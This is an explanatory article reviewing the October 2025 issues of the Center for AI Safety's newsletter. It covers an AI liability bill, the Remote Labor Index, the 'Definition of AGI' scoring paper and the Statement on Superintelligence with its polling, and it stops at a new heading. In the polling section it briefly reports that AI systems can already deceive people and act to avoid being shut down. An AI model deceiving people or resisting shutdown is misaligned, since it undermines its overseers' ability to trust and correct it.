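# The AI Safety Newsletter in October 2025: A Definition of AGI, the Statement on Superintelligence and OpenAI's Recapitalization

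## What is the AI Safety Newsletter, and what did its October 2025 issues report?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a digest of news about artificial intelligence and its risks, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale harms from AI, and its director is the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Two issues came out in October 2025, number 64 on the 16th and number 65 on the 29th.

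Those two issues reported three events. One was a paper that defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by scoring AI models against a theory of human intelligence. AGI is roughly an AI with the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Another was a public call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The third was the restructuring of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, around a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

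The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) writes the newsletter for people without a technical background. Its job advertisement, *Newsletter Editor*, lists the audience as researchers, policymakers, practitioners and "concerned citizens". An issue usually has two or three short articles, and most of their paragraphs open by stating the point bluntly. The articles are followed by "In Other News", a list of links with a sentence on each.

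The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was looking for a newsletter writer when the October issues appeared. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, from September 2025, the previous writer, who signed only as Corin, announced that they were leaving for law school. Issue 64 repeated the appeal for a replacement and issue 65 dropped it, but neither issue's text names an author. According to the job advertisement, the editor was to pick and draft the stories, and colleagues, including the executive director, were to approve the selection early in the week and ask for revisions before release.

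CAIS has since filled the post. In the newsletter's archive, Laura Hiscott shares the byline with Hendrycks and CAIS from June 2026 onwards, and Alice Blair joins them on two issues. Issue 86 came out on 24 November 2026. The newsletter was advertised as weekly, but in 2026 it has come out about once a fortnight.

### What the two issues contained

| Issue | Story | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
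| 64 | The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill on liability | 330 words |
| 64 | China's export controls on rare earths | 375 words |
| 64 | The paper defining AGI | 320 words |
| 64 | Ten other stories | one sentence each |
| 65 | The Remote Labor Index | 190 words |
| 65 | The Statement on Superintelligence | 330 words |
| 65 | Nine other stories, including OpenAI's restructuring | one sentence each |

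Issue 65 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered OpenAI's restructuring in 18 words, between items on a $500-a-month home robot and Anthropic's expansion onto a million Google chips. The coverage may have been brief because the news was a day old when the issue went out, but issue 66 didn't return to the subject.

The other links in issue 64 were a mixture. They included OpenAI's video model Sora 2, an open-source tool from Anthropic for auditing how models behave, and OpenAI's subpoena of the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law SB 53. Issue 65 noted a Senate bill to give American buyers first call on American AI chips, and the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two state legislators behind AI safety bills. (Bores lost his Democratic primary in New York, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported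 in July 2026.)

### The AI LEAD Act

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* led with a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced at the end of September 2025. American law generally lets people sue a company whose product has harmed them. Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product, and the Center argued in the newsletter that this uncertainty might deter people from suing.

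Its main example was a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. It reported that a federal judge had ruled that the system counted as a product. A law firm's briefing, Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), describes the ruling more narrowly, as allowing product liability claims over a young user's suicide to proceed. The ruling is encouraging for plaintiffs, but it comes from one court at an early stage of one case, while the bill would settle nationwide whether AI systems count as products.

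Under the bill a developer would be liable for harm on any of four grounds:

1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care in its instructions or warnings.
3. The developer broke an express warranty.
4. The developer sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The newsletter described the fourth ground as a defect that "permitted unreasonably dangerous misuse". PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, a page that tracks the bill, describes it as strict liability for unreasonably dangerous products. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show carelessness, and PolicySoup's description does not mention misuse. The difference matters because a chatbot could hurt someone who was using it as its maker intended.

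For claims about design, the bill also requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A reader quoted this test in a comment on the copy of issue 64 that the Center for AI Safety posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader liked the pressure it would put on companies to keep up with safety techniques, but worried that a court might call a design "reasonable" because it protects users today, even if it involved a training method that safety researchers regard as dangerous in the long run. The worry is fair because the test concerns harm to the claimant, and some of the harm from unsafe designs falls on others.

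The US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals could sue. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable if they substantially modified or misused it. Developers could not use consumer contracts to limit their liability, foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to accept lawsuits, and states could pass stricter laws. The sponsors' announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, stressed the protection of children, which issue 64 left out. According to PolicyRisk, another tracking site, the bill treats a risk to users under 18 as likely not "open and obvious", so a company would find it harder to argue that a child should have seen the danger.

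The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup lists no later action. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed only one enacted law on 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The AI LEAD Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

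### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are metals used in chips, electric motors and weapons, and China has a near-monopoly on producing them. In October 2025 its Ministry of Commerce announced that, from 1 December, companies would need a Chinese licence to export products containing Chinese rare earths. The rules banned exports for military use and required case-by-case review where the metals would help develop the most advanced chips (below 14 nanometres). President Trump responded with an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and controls on exports of critical software, both due to take effect on 1 November.

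Issue 64 quoted the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wrote that aggressive enforcement could mean "lights out" for the American AI boom. It also said that China might scale back the controls to calm the confrontation, or in exchange for lower tariffs or better access to AI chips.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the day after issue 65 came out. China agreed to suspend the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States dropped the extra 100% tariff. The new licensing system therefore did not take effect on 1 December 2025. But the suspension did not repeal the rules, and the newsletter's other point, that the United States should build its own production capacity, did not depend on whether China enforced them that winter.

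### The Remote Labor Index

The first article in issue 65 covered the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which CAIS built with the data company Scale AI. The RLI measures how many real freelance jobs an AI agent can complete from start to finish. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it open files, run programs and work through a task by itself.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the jobs for *Remote Labor Index* by starting from the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork. They removed categories that need physical labour, take months to assess (such as improving a site's search ranking) or are awkward to inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). For the remaining 43, they advertised for freelancers and bought samples of their past work, at an average of $41 each. They recruited 358 freelancers and received 550 projects. After several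 rounds of checking and some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis.

Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few much larger ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human evaluators rate the agent's work against the professional's as worse, meaning a reasonable client would reject it; as good, meaning the client would accept it; or better. The automation rate is the share of projects rated at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports that three evaluators vote on each project, with 94.4% agreement. That figure is less impressive than it looks because when nearly every project fails, evaluators will agree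 nearly all the time even if they differ on the few borderline cases. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would still agree on about 95% of them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five and GPT-5 four, so their ranking means little. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of amateurish quality and 35.7% were incomplete, with problems such as truncated videos and missing files.

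Anthropic's Fable 5 now has the best published result, 15.8%, or 38 projects. Its score was briefly 16.1% because, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained, evaluators had covered only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026. The leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so 15.8% probably understates what current models can do.

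Some of the sixfold rise comes from running the agents under better conditions. The original runs had a budget of $30 per task. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a default of $50 for the newer models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The newer runs also allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. CAIS did not publish results for the October 2025 models under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much of the gain comes from the models themselves.

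CAIS also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which would have made the index much cheaper to run. The judge ranked the models well, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one of those projects, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude. An evaluator has to be able to open the 3D file to notice this.

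Issue 65 concluded from the 2.5% that AIs could not yet automate "most economically valuable work", but the index covers a narrower range of work. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to a client, which would probably be hard for an agent, and back-end programming, where models are strong. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. A rising score is good evidence that agents are becoming more useful for this kind of commission, but weaker evidence about whether they can take over jobs.

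### How reliable is the newsletter?

The newsletter is a useful guide to what happened in a given fortnight. It covered events that mattered, and its guess about China was right. Its weak points are disclosure and detail.

Two of the five full articles in October 2025 were about CAIS's own projects. Issue 65 disclosed this by naming CAIS in the headline of the item on the Remote Labor Index, but issue 64 attributed the AGI paper to "a large group of people in AI" and named Hendrycks first without telling readers that he directs the organisation that publishes the newsletter. If the editorial process described in the job advertisement was already in use, he may also have approved the item. Issue 66 did call both the definition and the index CAIS's own, but issue 76 reported Fable 5's score on the index without mentioning that CAIS had helped to create it.

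The content also shows enthusiasm for the publisher's own project. Issue 65 called the index "the first benchmark of its kind". Mazeika and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They cite an earlier study as the most similar to theirs and say that it found models near human parity on some professional tasks. The newsletter gave the 2.5% figure without that comparison.

Issue 64 also mistakenly referred to "the anticipated GPT-5", about two months after the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* had reported the model's release in August under the headline "OpenAI Releases GPT-5". Issue 64's web address mistakenly carries the number 63, which belongs to the September issue on SB 53, so its title and date are more reliable for citation.

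## How does "A Definition of AGI" produce a score, and is the score sound?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), covered in issue 64, scores an AI model on ten mental abilities and adds the scores up to a total between 0% and 100%. It gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. (The first version of the paper, like the newsletter, had GPT-5 at 58%.) The separate scores are useful because they show what a model can't do. The total is much less reliable because it depends on debatable choices about weights, tools and tests.

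The paper has 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about language models. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The definition leaves out physical skills, and the score isn't meant to predict how many jobs AI can do. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring that.

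### How the marks add up

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on others, the tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it, openly or implicitly.

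Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10%, and split that 10% among narrow abilities. Mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A person tests the model on each narrow ability and decides how many points it has earned, guided by the authors' task descriptions, some examples and, for certain tasks, a pass mark on an existing dataset. The authors accept that two graders might reach different totals.

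| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to changing rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds; most of the tasks with images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
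| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations; a third of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; scanning; parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds; rhythm; music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Seven of those points came from reasoning, six each from mathematics and hearing, four each from vision and from reading and writing, two from working memory and one from general knowledge.

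Many of the points are all-or-nothing, which hides progress. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80% on each of five datasets. GPT-5 got neither point, although *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of one dataset, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o the year before. (Adam Khoja co-wrote the AGI paper, and Laura Hiscott now shares the newsletter's byline.)

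Full marks are also harder to get than the definition suggests. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. Full marks on this test require a score at or above the 90th percentile, which about nine in ten people would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree. Plenty of well-educated adults would therefore score below 100%, but the paper doesn't report a total score for people, so it doesn't show how far below.

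### How GPT-5 got zero for memory

Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience. "A Definition of AGI" gives 4 points for linking things (such as a face and a name), 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for remembering things exactly.

One of those points is for story recall. The model reads a new 3,000-word story with several characters and interlocking plots, then goes through "48 hours' worth of experiences", which "A Definition of AGI" doesn't define as a number of words or hours of video. The grader then opens a new session, switches off external tools such as internet search, and asks about the plot and the characters' motives. The other tasks work similarly, with phone numbers, limericks, diagrams, or a user's standing request to use the Oxford comma.

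GPT-5 fails all of these because its parameters stay fixed after training and a new session begins without the text of the old one, so it has nothing to recall. The zero is one of the more reliable scores in the table because it doesn't depend on how generous the grader is, though it does depend on the rule about tools.

### Which tools should count?

People work around the missing memory by pasting a whole codebase into the model's context window (the text it can work with at one time) or by connecting the model to a tool that searches stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They argue that the weakness still shows on harder tasks. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and become impractical when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.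 A search tool can retrieve a fact, but the model doesn't learn from retrieving it. People who mistake the workaround for the ability may misjudge how close AGI is.

Deciding which workarounds to exclude is difficult. The authors ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which lets it write out a chain of thought before it answers some questions. That also uses a strength (producing text) to make up for a weakness (solving logic problems in one go). If inefficiency and heavy resource use make a workaround a contortion, chain of thought should probably count as one. Yet the points GPT-5 earns that way count toward its score, while a model that looks up its own saved notes would get no points for memory.

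The rule has a reasonable defence. People sit intelligence tests without a phone or a notebook, but they are free to think, and chain of thought is closer to thinking than to looking something up. So the rule suits a measure of what a model can do unaided. It is a poor guide to what the whole products that companies sell can do. It could also misjudge a future AI whose design permanently includes a separate memory store, since the grader might switch the store off and then mark the system down for forgetting. "A Definition of AGI" also makes an exception to the rule by allowing search for the 1 point on current affairs.

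### Is an average the right way to combine the marks?

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with no lasting memory, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting all ten individual scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights on similar grounds, since a system that scores 90% for speed gets nine points even if it can't retain anything new.

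Different weights wouldn't change the score much. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 52% if memory storage counted double, and rise to 63% if it didn't count at all. The bigger problem is that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whatever the weights.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines the ten marks using a family of averages that give low marks more weight as a number p falls. Each average raises the marks to the power p, takes the mean of the results, and then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the marks' product. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low marks reduce even more. Fourati's score is the average over every p from −1 to 1. Using the marks from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores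 24%.

With this method, a zero for one ability makes the whole score zero, whatever the other nine marks are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one in a million. But nothing about GPT-5's memory makes one in a million a better figure than one in a hundred, and the choice has a large effect. Written as fractions, GPT-5's nine other marks in the revised table multiply to about 0.0073. Replacing the zero with one in a million gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with one in a hundred gives about 39%.

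| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean, zero replaced by one in a million | Geometric mean, zero replaced by one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 15% | 39% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Nine perfect marks, no memory storage | 90% | 25% | 63% |

The headline figure of 24% has the same weakness, because if any of a model's scores is zero, most of the averages with a negative p are close to zero. Fourati defends the figure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things on different scales and could easily be similar by chance.

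Fourati is right that a system without memory should lose more than ten points out of a hundred. How many more is a matter of judgement that can't be reduced to a formula. A reader who wants to know about GPT-5's memory is better off looking at its memory score, which is zero.

### Do the tests measure the same thing in a machine?

CHC theory describes differences among people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, objects that standardising a test on people doesn't show that the test measures the same ability in a machine.

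In the AGI paper's results, for example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing, including essays, but zero for letter tasks such as counting the r's in "raspberry". That combination would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failure to the way language models process text, which is in chunks called tokens instead of letter by letter. The task tests whether a child has learned to read, but GPT-4's score mostly reflects the format in which it receives text.

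Raven's matrices have a similar problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles are described in writing instead of shown as pictures. Most people see the shapes without effort, so the puzzles measure their reasoning, but the picture version partly measures a model's vision. "A Definition of AGI" sensibly splits the induction points equally between the two formats. Poor vision can still lower a model's scores for reasoning, working memory, speed and visual processing, so the ten abilities are less separate than they appear in the table.

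Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. Among people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tasks well. They say this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same 10% as everything else. But psychologists derived CHC theory from correlations of this kind. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlation between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

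Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI models' scores on four public benchmarks. A single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had just four models, so the drop may not be real, but it would make sense if companies had begun to train models to be especially good at reasoning. If the abilities are less correlated in newer models, a high score on one predicts the others less well, which is a reason to test all ten and to distrust a single total.

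Models may also have seen the questions before. Many of the tests are public datasets, some from 2019 or earlier, and others are American school exams, though the authors kept the two sets of Raven's matrices private. Some of the examples are also rather particular to the people who wrote them. One involves the map of the video game *Super Metroid*, and another asks for Dan Hendrycks's birthday.

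"A Definition of AGI" recommends that graders reword the questions or write similar new ones, to catch a model that has memorised the answers. It also says that its definition consists of tasks, not datasets, so passing a dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient, and graders can switch to better tests as these appear. This is an advantage over a fixed benchmark, which goes out of date. But the appendices often treat a dataset as sufficient, subject to checks for memorisation. For example, a score above 95% on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, earns both of the points for arithmetic. Changing the tests would also make scores from different years harder to compare.

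### When might a model reach 95%?

Khoja and Hiscott used the table to work out what remained to be done. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing, speed and working memory. They were also optimistic about hallucinations. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often. They thought memory storage, however, would take a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

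Khoja then personally forecast a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The newsletter shortened this to a forecast of "AGI", which the paper defines as a score of 100%. The difference matters because a model could fail the hallucination test completely, lose 4 points, and still pass Khoja's threshold.

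Khoja and Hiscott also described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. It has roughly half the points, but that is a poor guide to how much work remains, because they say the ten points for memory will be much harder to earn than the four that GPT-5 lost on hearing.

### Has AGI already arrived?

*A Definition of AGI* was meant to make arguments about AGI more productive by defining the term precisely, but the debate has continued. In the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The philosophy site Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

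Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that companies increasingly train their models to do well on them. They add that a system can give the right answers without having the ability those answers would indicate in a person. Their example is an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

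This warning is fair, but it also applies to the AGI Score, which Marcus helped develop. Graders mark what a model does and can't see whether it reached its answer the way a person would. If behaviour is never enough to establish AGI, a score of 100% wouldn't establish it either.

Later evidence has weakened another part of the reply, in which Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly fast searching and recombining of known techniques. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240. The model could not have memorised this result, because nobody had proved it before. This is better evidence of ability than a benchmark score, though it comes from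 a single field and the dispute is about generality.

Some of the disagreement is about which definition to use. Aguilera Briones examined whether several kinds of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance, and not under the CHC-based definition.

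OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, nonetheless said "welcome to the AGI era" at the press briefing for Astra, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The most striking evidence for his claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

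ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that software, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The 37-point gap raises the argument about tools again, since the same model's score depends on what the testers let it keep. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they don't capture the complexity of the real world.

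An AGI Score for Astra would at least allow a comparison with GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website for Hendrycks, Song and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. One of GPT-5's low marks looks out of date as a guide to current models. It scored 0 out of 1 for adaptation, which means inferring a rule from feedback and dropping it when the rule changes. The paper relates this item to ARC-AGI-3. Astra would very probably earn the point, although the official test is a card-sorting task rather than ARC-AGI-3.

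The evidence on the other low marks is thinner. OpenAI reports that Astra makes fewer false claims about its own capabilities, but GPT-5 lost its 4 points for hallucinations on questions about the world. Astra can also keep notes when its context window fills up, and search the earlier text. That is useful for long projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues exclude this sort of workaround, so it wouldn't change the zero for memory storage.

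## What does the Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and do the objections hold?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would end only once scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project also has "strong public buy-in". Even a technical solution that satisfied every scientist would therefore not be enough if most people still opposed building superintelligence.

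The critics found real gaps in the Statement as a policy. Their case is weaker as a reason to refuse to sign it.

### What the demand leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence only in a paragraph of context above the demand, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the definition in the AGI paper. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead. (Its page is now dated March 2026.) An AI that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but was very bad at managing a team might be superintelligent under the announcement's wording but not under the statement's.

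The Statement doesn't name an enforcer, which could be a national government or a treaty body. It doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree, or how many. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best, but they also have a financial stake in the answer. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and each could give a different result.

CAIS's newsletter called the demand a moratorium. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading is generous, since the Statement uses the word "prohibition", but he has a point because a company would have to stop only if its work counted as developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban until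 the technology "can be deployed safely". The Statement goes further, since it would also prohibit building a superintelligence and keeping it in the laboratory.

### How it differs from the two letters of 2023

FLI had made a more immediate request in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, although Elon Musk signed the request and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts the total number of signatories at over 33,700.

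In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask for any law or change in what companies were doing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, and their companies went on building more capable models.

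In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz places the 2025 Statement between the two. It is more specific than a call to make AI risk a priority, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI. Mowshowitz signed the Statement, and he thinks the pause letter did lasting damage because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause. The critics' reaction in 2025 fits his account. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the new text a "Stop AI" letter, although it concerns superintelligence, which Krishnan doesn't expect any time soon.

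### Who signed?

The scientists who signed include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Nobel-winning physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather. The political figures include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Religious signatories include the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, will.i.am and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex signed too.

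Fewer people inside the industry signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The only two company executives it names are Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang, head of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI. It doesn't name Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. They had been willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a priority, but a prohibition would apply to their own plans.

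| When | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Launch, 22 October 2025 | over 800 |
| Evening of the same day | over 15,000 |
| When Mowshowitz wrote, within days | 32,214 |
| CAIS's newsletter, 29 October | over 50,000 |
| FLI's October newsletter | almost 65,000 in the text, "over 65,000" in the headline |
| July 2026 | 71,390 |

The last figure includes 5,000 names from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. If the October count left those out, FLI's own list grew by only about 1,400 in the following nine months. Most signatories signed in the first ten days, while the story was in the news.

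The range of signatories matters more than their number. Anyone can sign an online petition, and 71,390 people are a small share of most countries' voters. But Bannon and Rice agree on very little, so the fact that both signed is some evidence that worry about superintelligence is not confined to one party.

### What does the 64% in the poll mean?

FLI released a poll alongside the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 US adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that listed abilities such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

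The poll produced two separate results of 64%, which probably explains why the newsletter and the news site Axios described the figure differently.

Bryson Gillette's "not bought in" category combines people who say superhuman AI should never be developed with people who want it "developed only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe". The first group is 30% of adults, which leaves about 34% for the second. The newsletter described this result accurately.

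The other 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to FLI's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). This is weaker evidence because people could support as many approaches as they liked. Among those who knew least about AI, the pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% of that group supported unrestricted development. Some of them must have supported both, or come very close to doing so.

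So the category is the better guide to opinion on the Statement. It shows a majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions, but not 64% support for the Statement itself. The 30% who said "never" might not accept any conditions for lifting a ban, and the other 34% didn't say who should confirm that the technology was safe.

FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, went well beyond the data when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted it as quickly as possible. The remaining 95% included about 11% who were happy for companies to develop it through normal business processes and 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and neither group had asked for development to stop.

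Better-informed people were also more cautious, according to the poll. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were "not bought in", against 49% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and someone who has followed news of those behaviours is likely to be both well informed and worried. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development than the public overall.

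Some answers suggest that the questions confused people. Respondents had to say whether each risk was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others may have meant only that extinction is bad.

Independent surveys also found unease, but it was milder. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, starting two days after FLI's poll closed, and found "mixed views", with people seeing both risks and benefits. A national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and 2.5% said it was too slow.

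These surveys were about AI in general, so they don't contradict the 64%, but they suggest that the figure depends on first describing superhuman AI to respondents. In a YouGov poll that FLI cites, 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. In FLI's poll, 66% said potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The results are compatible, because a person can think extinction would be a good reason to stop without expecting it to happen.

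### Could anyone write the law?

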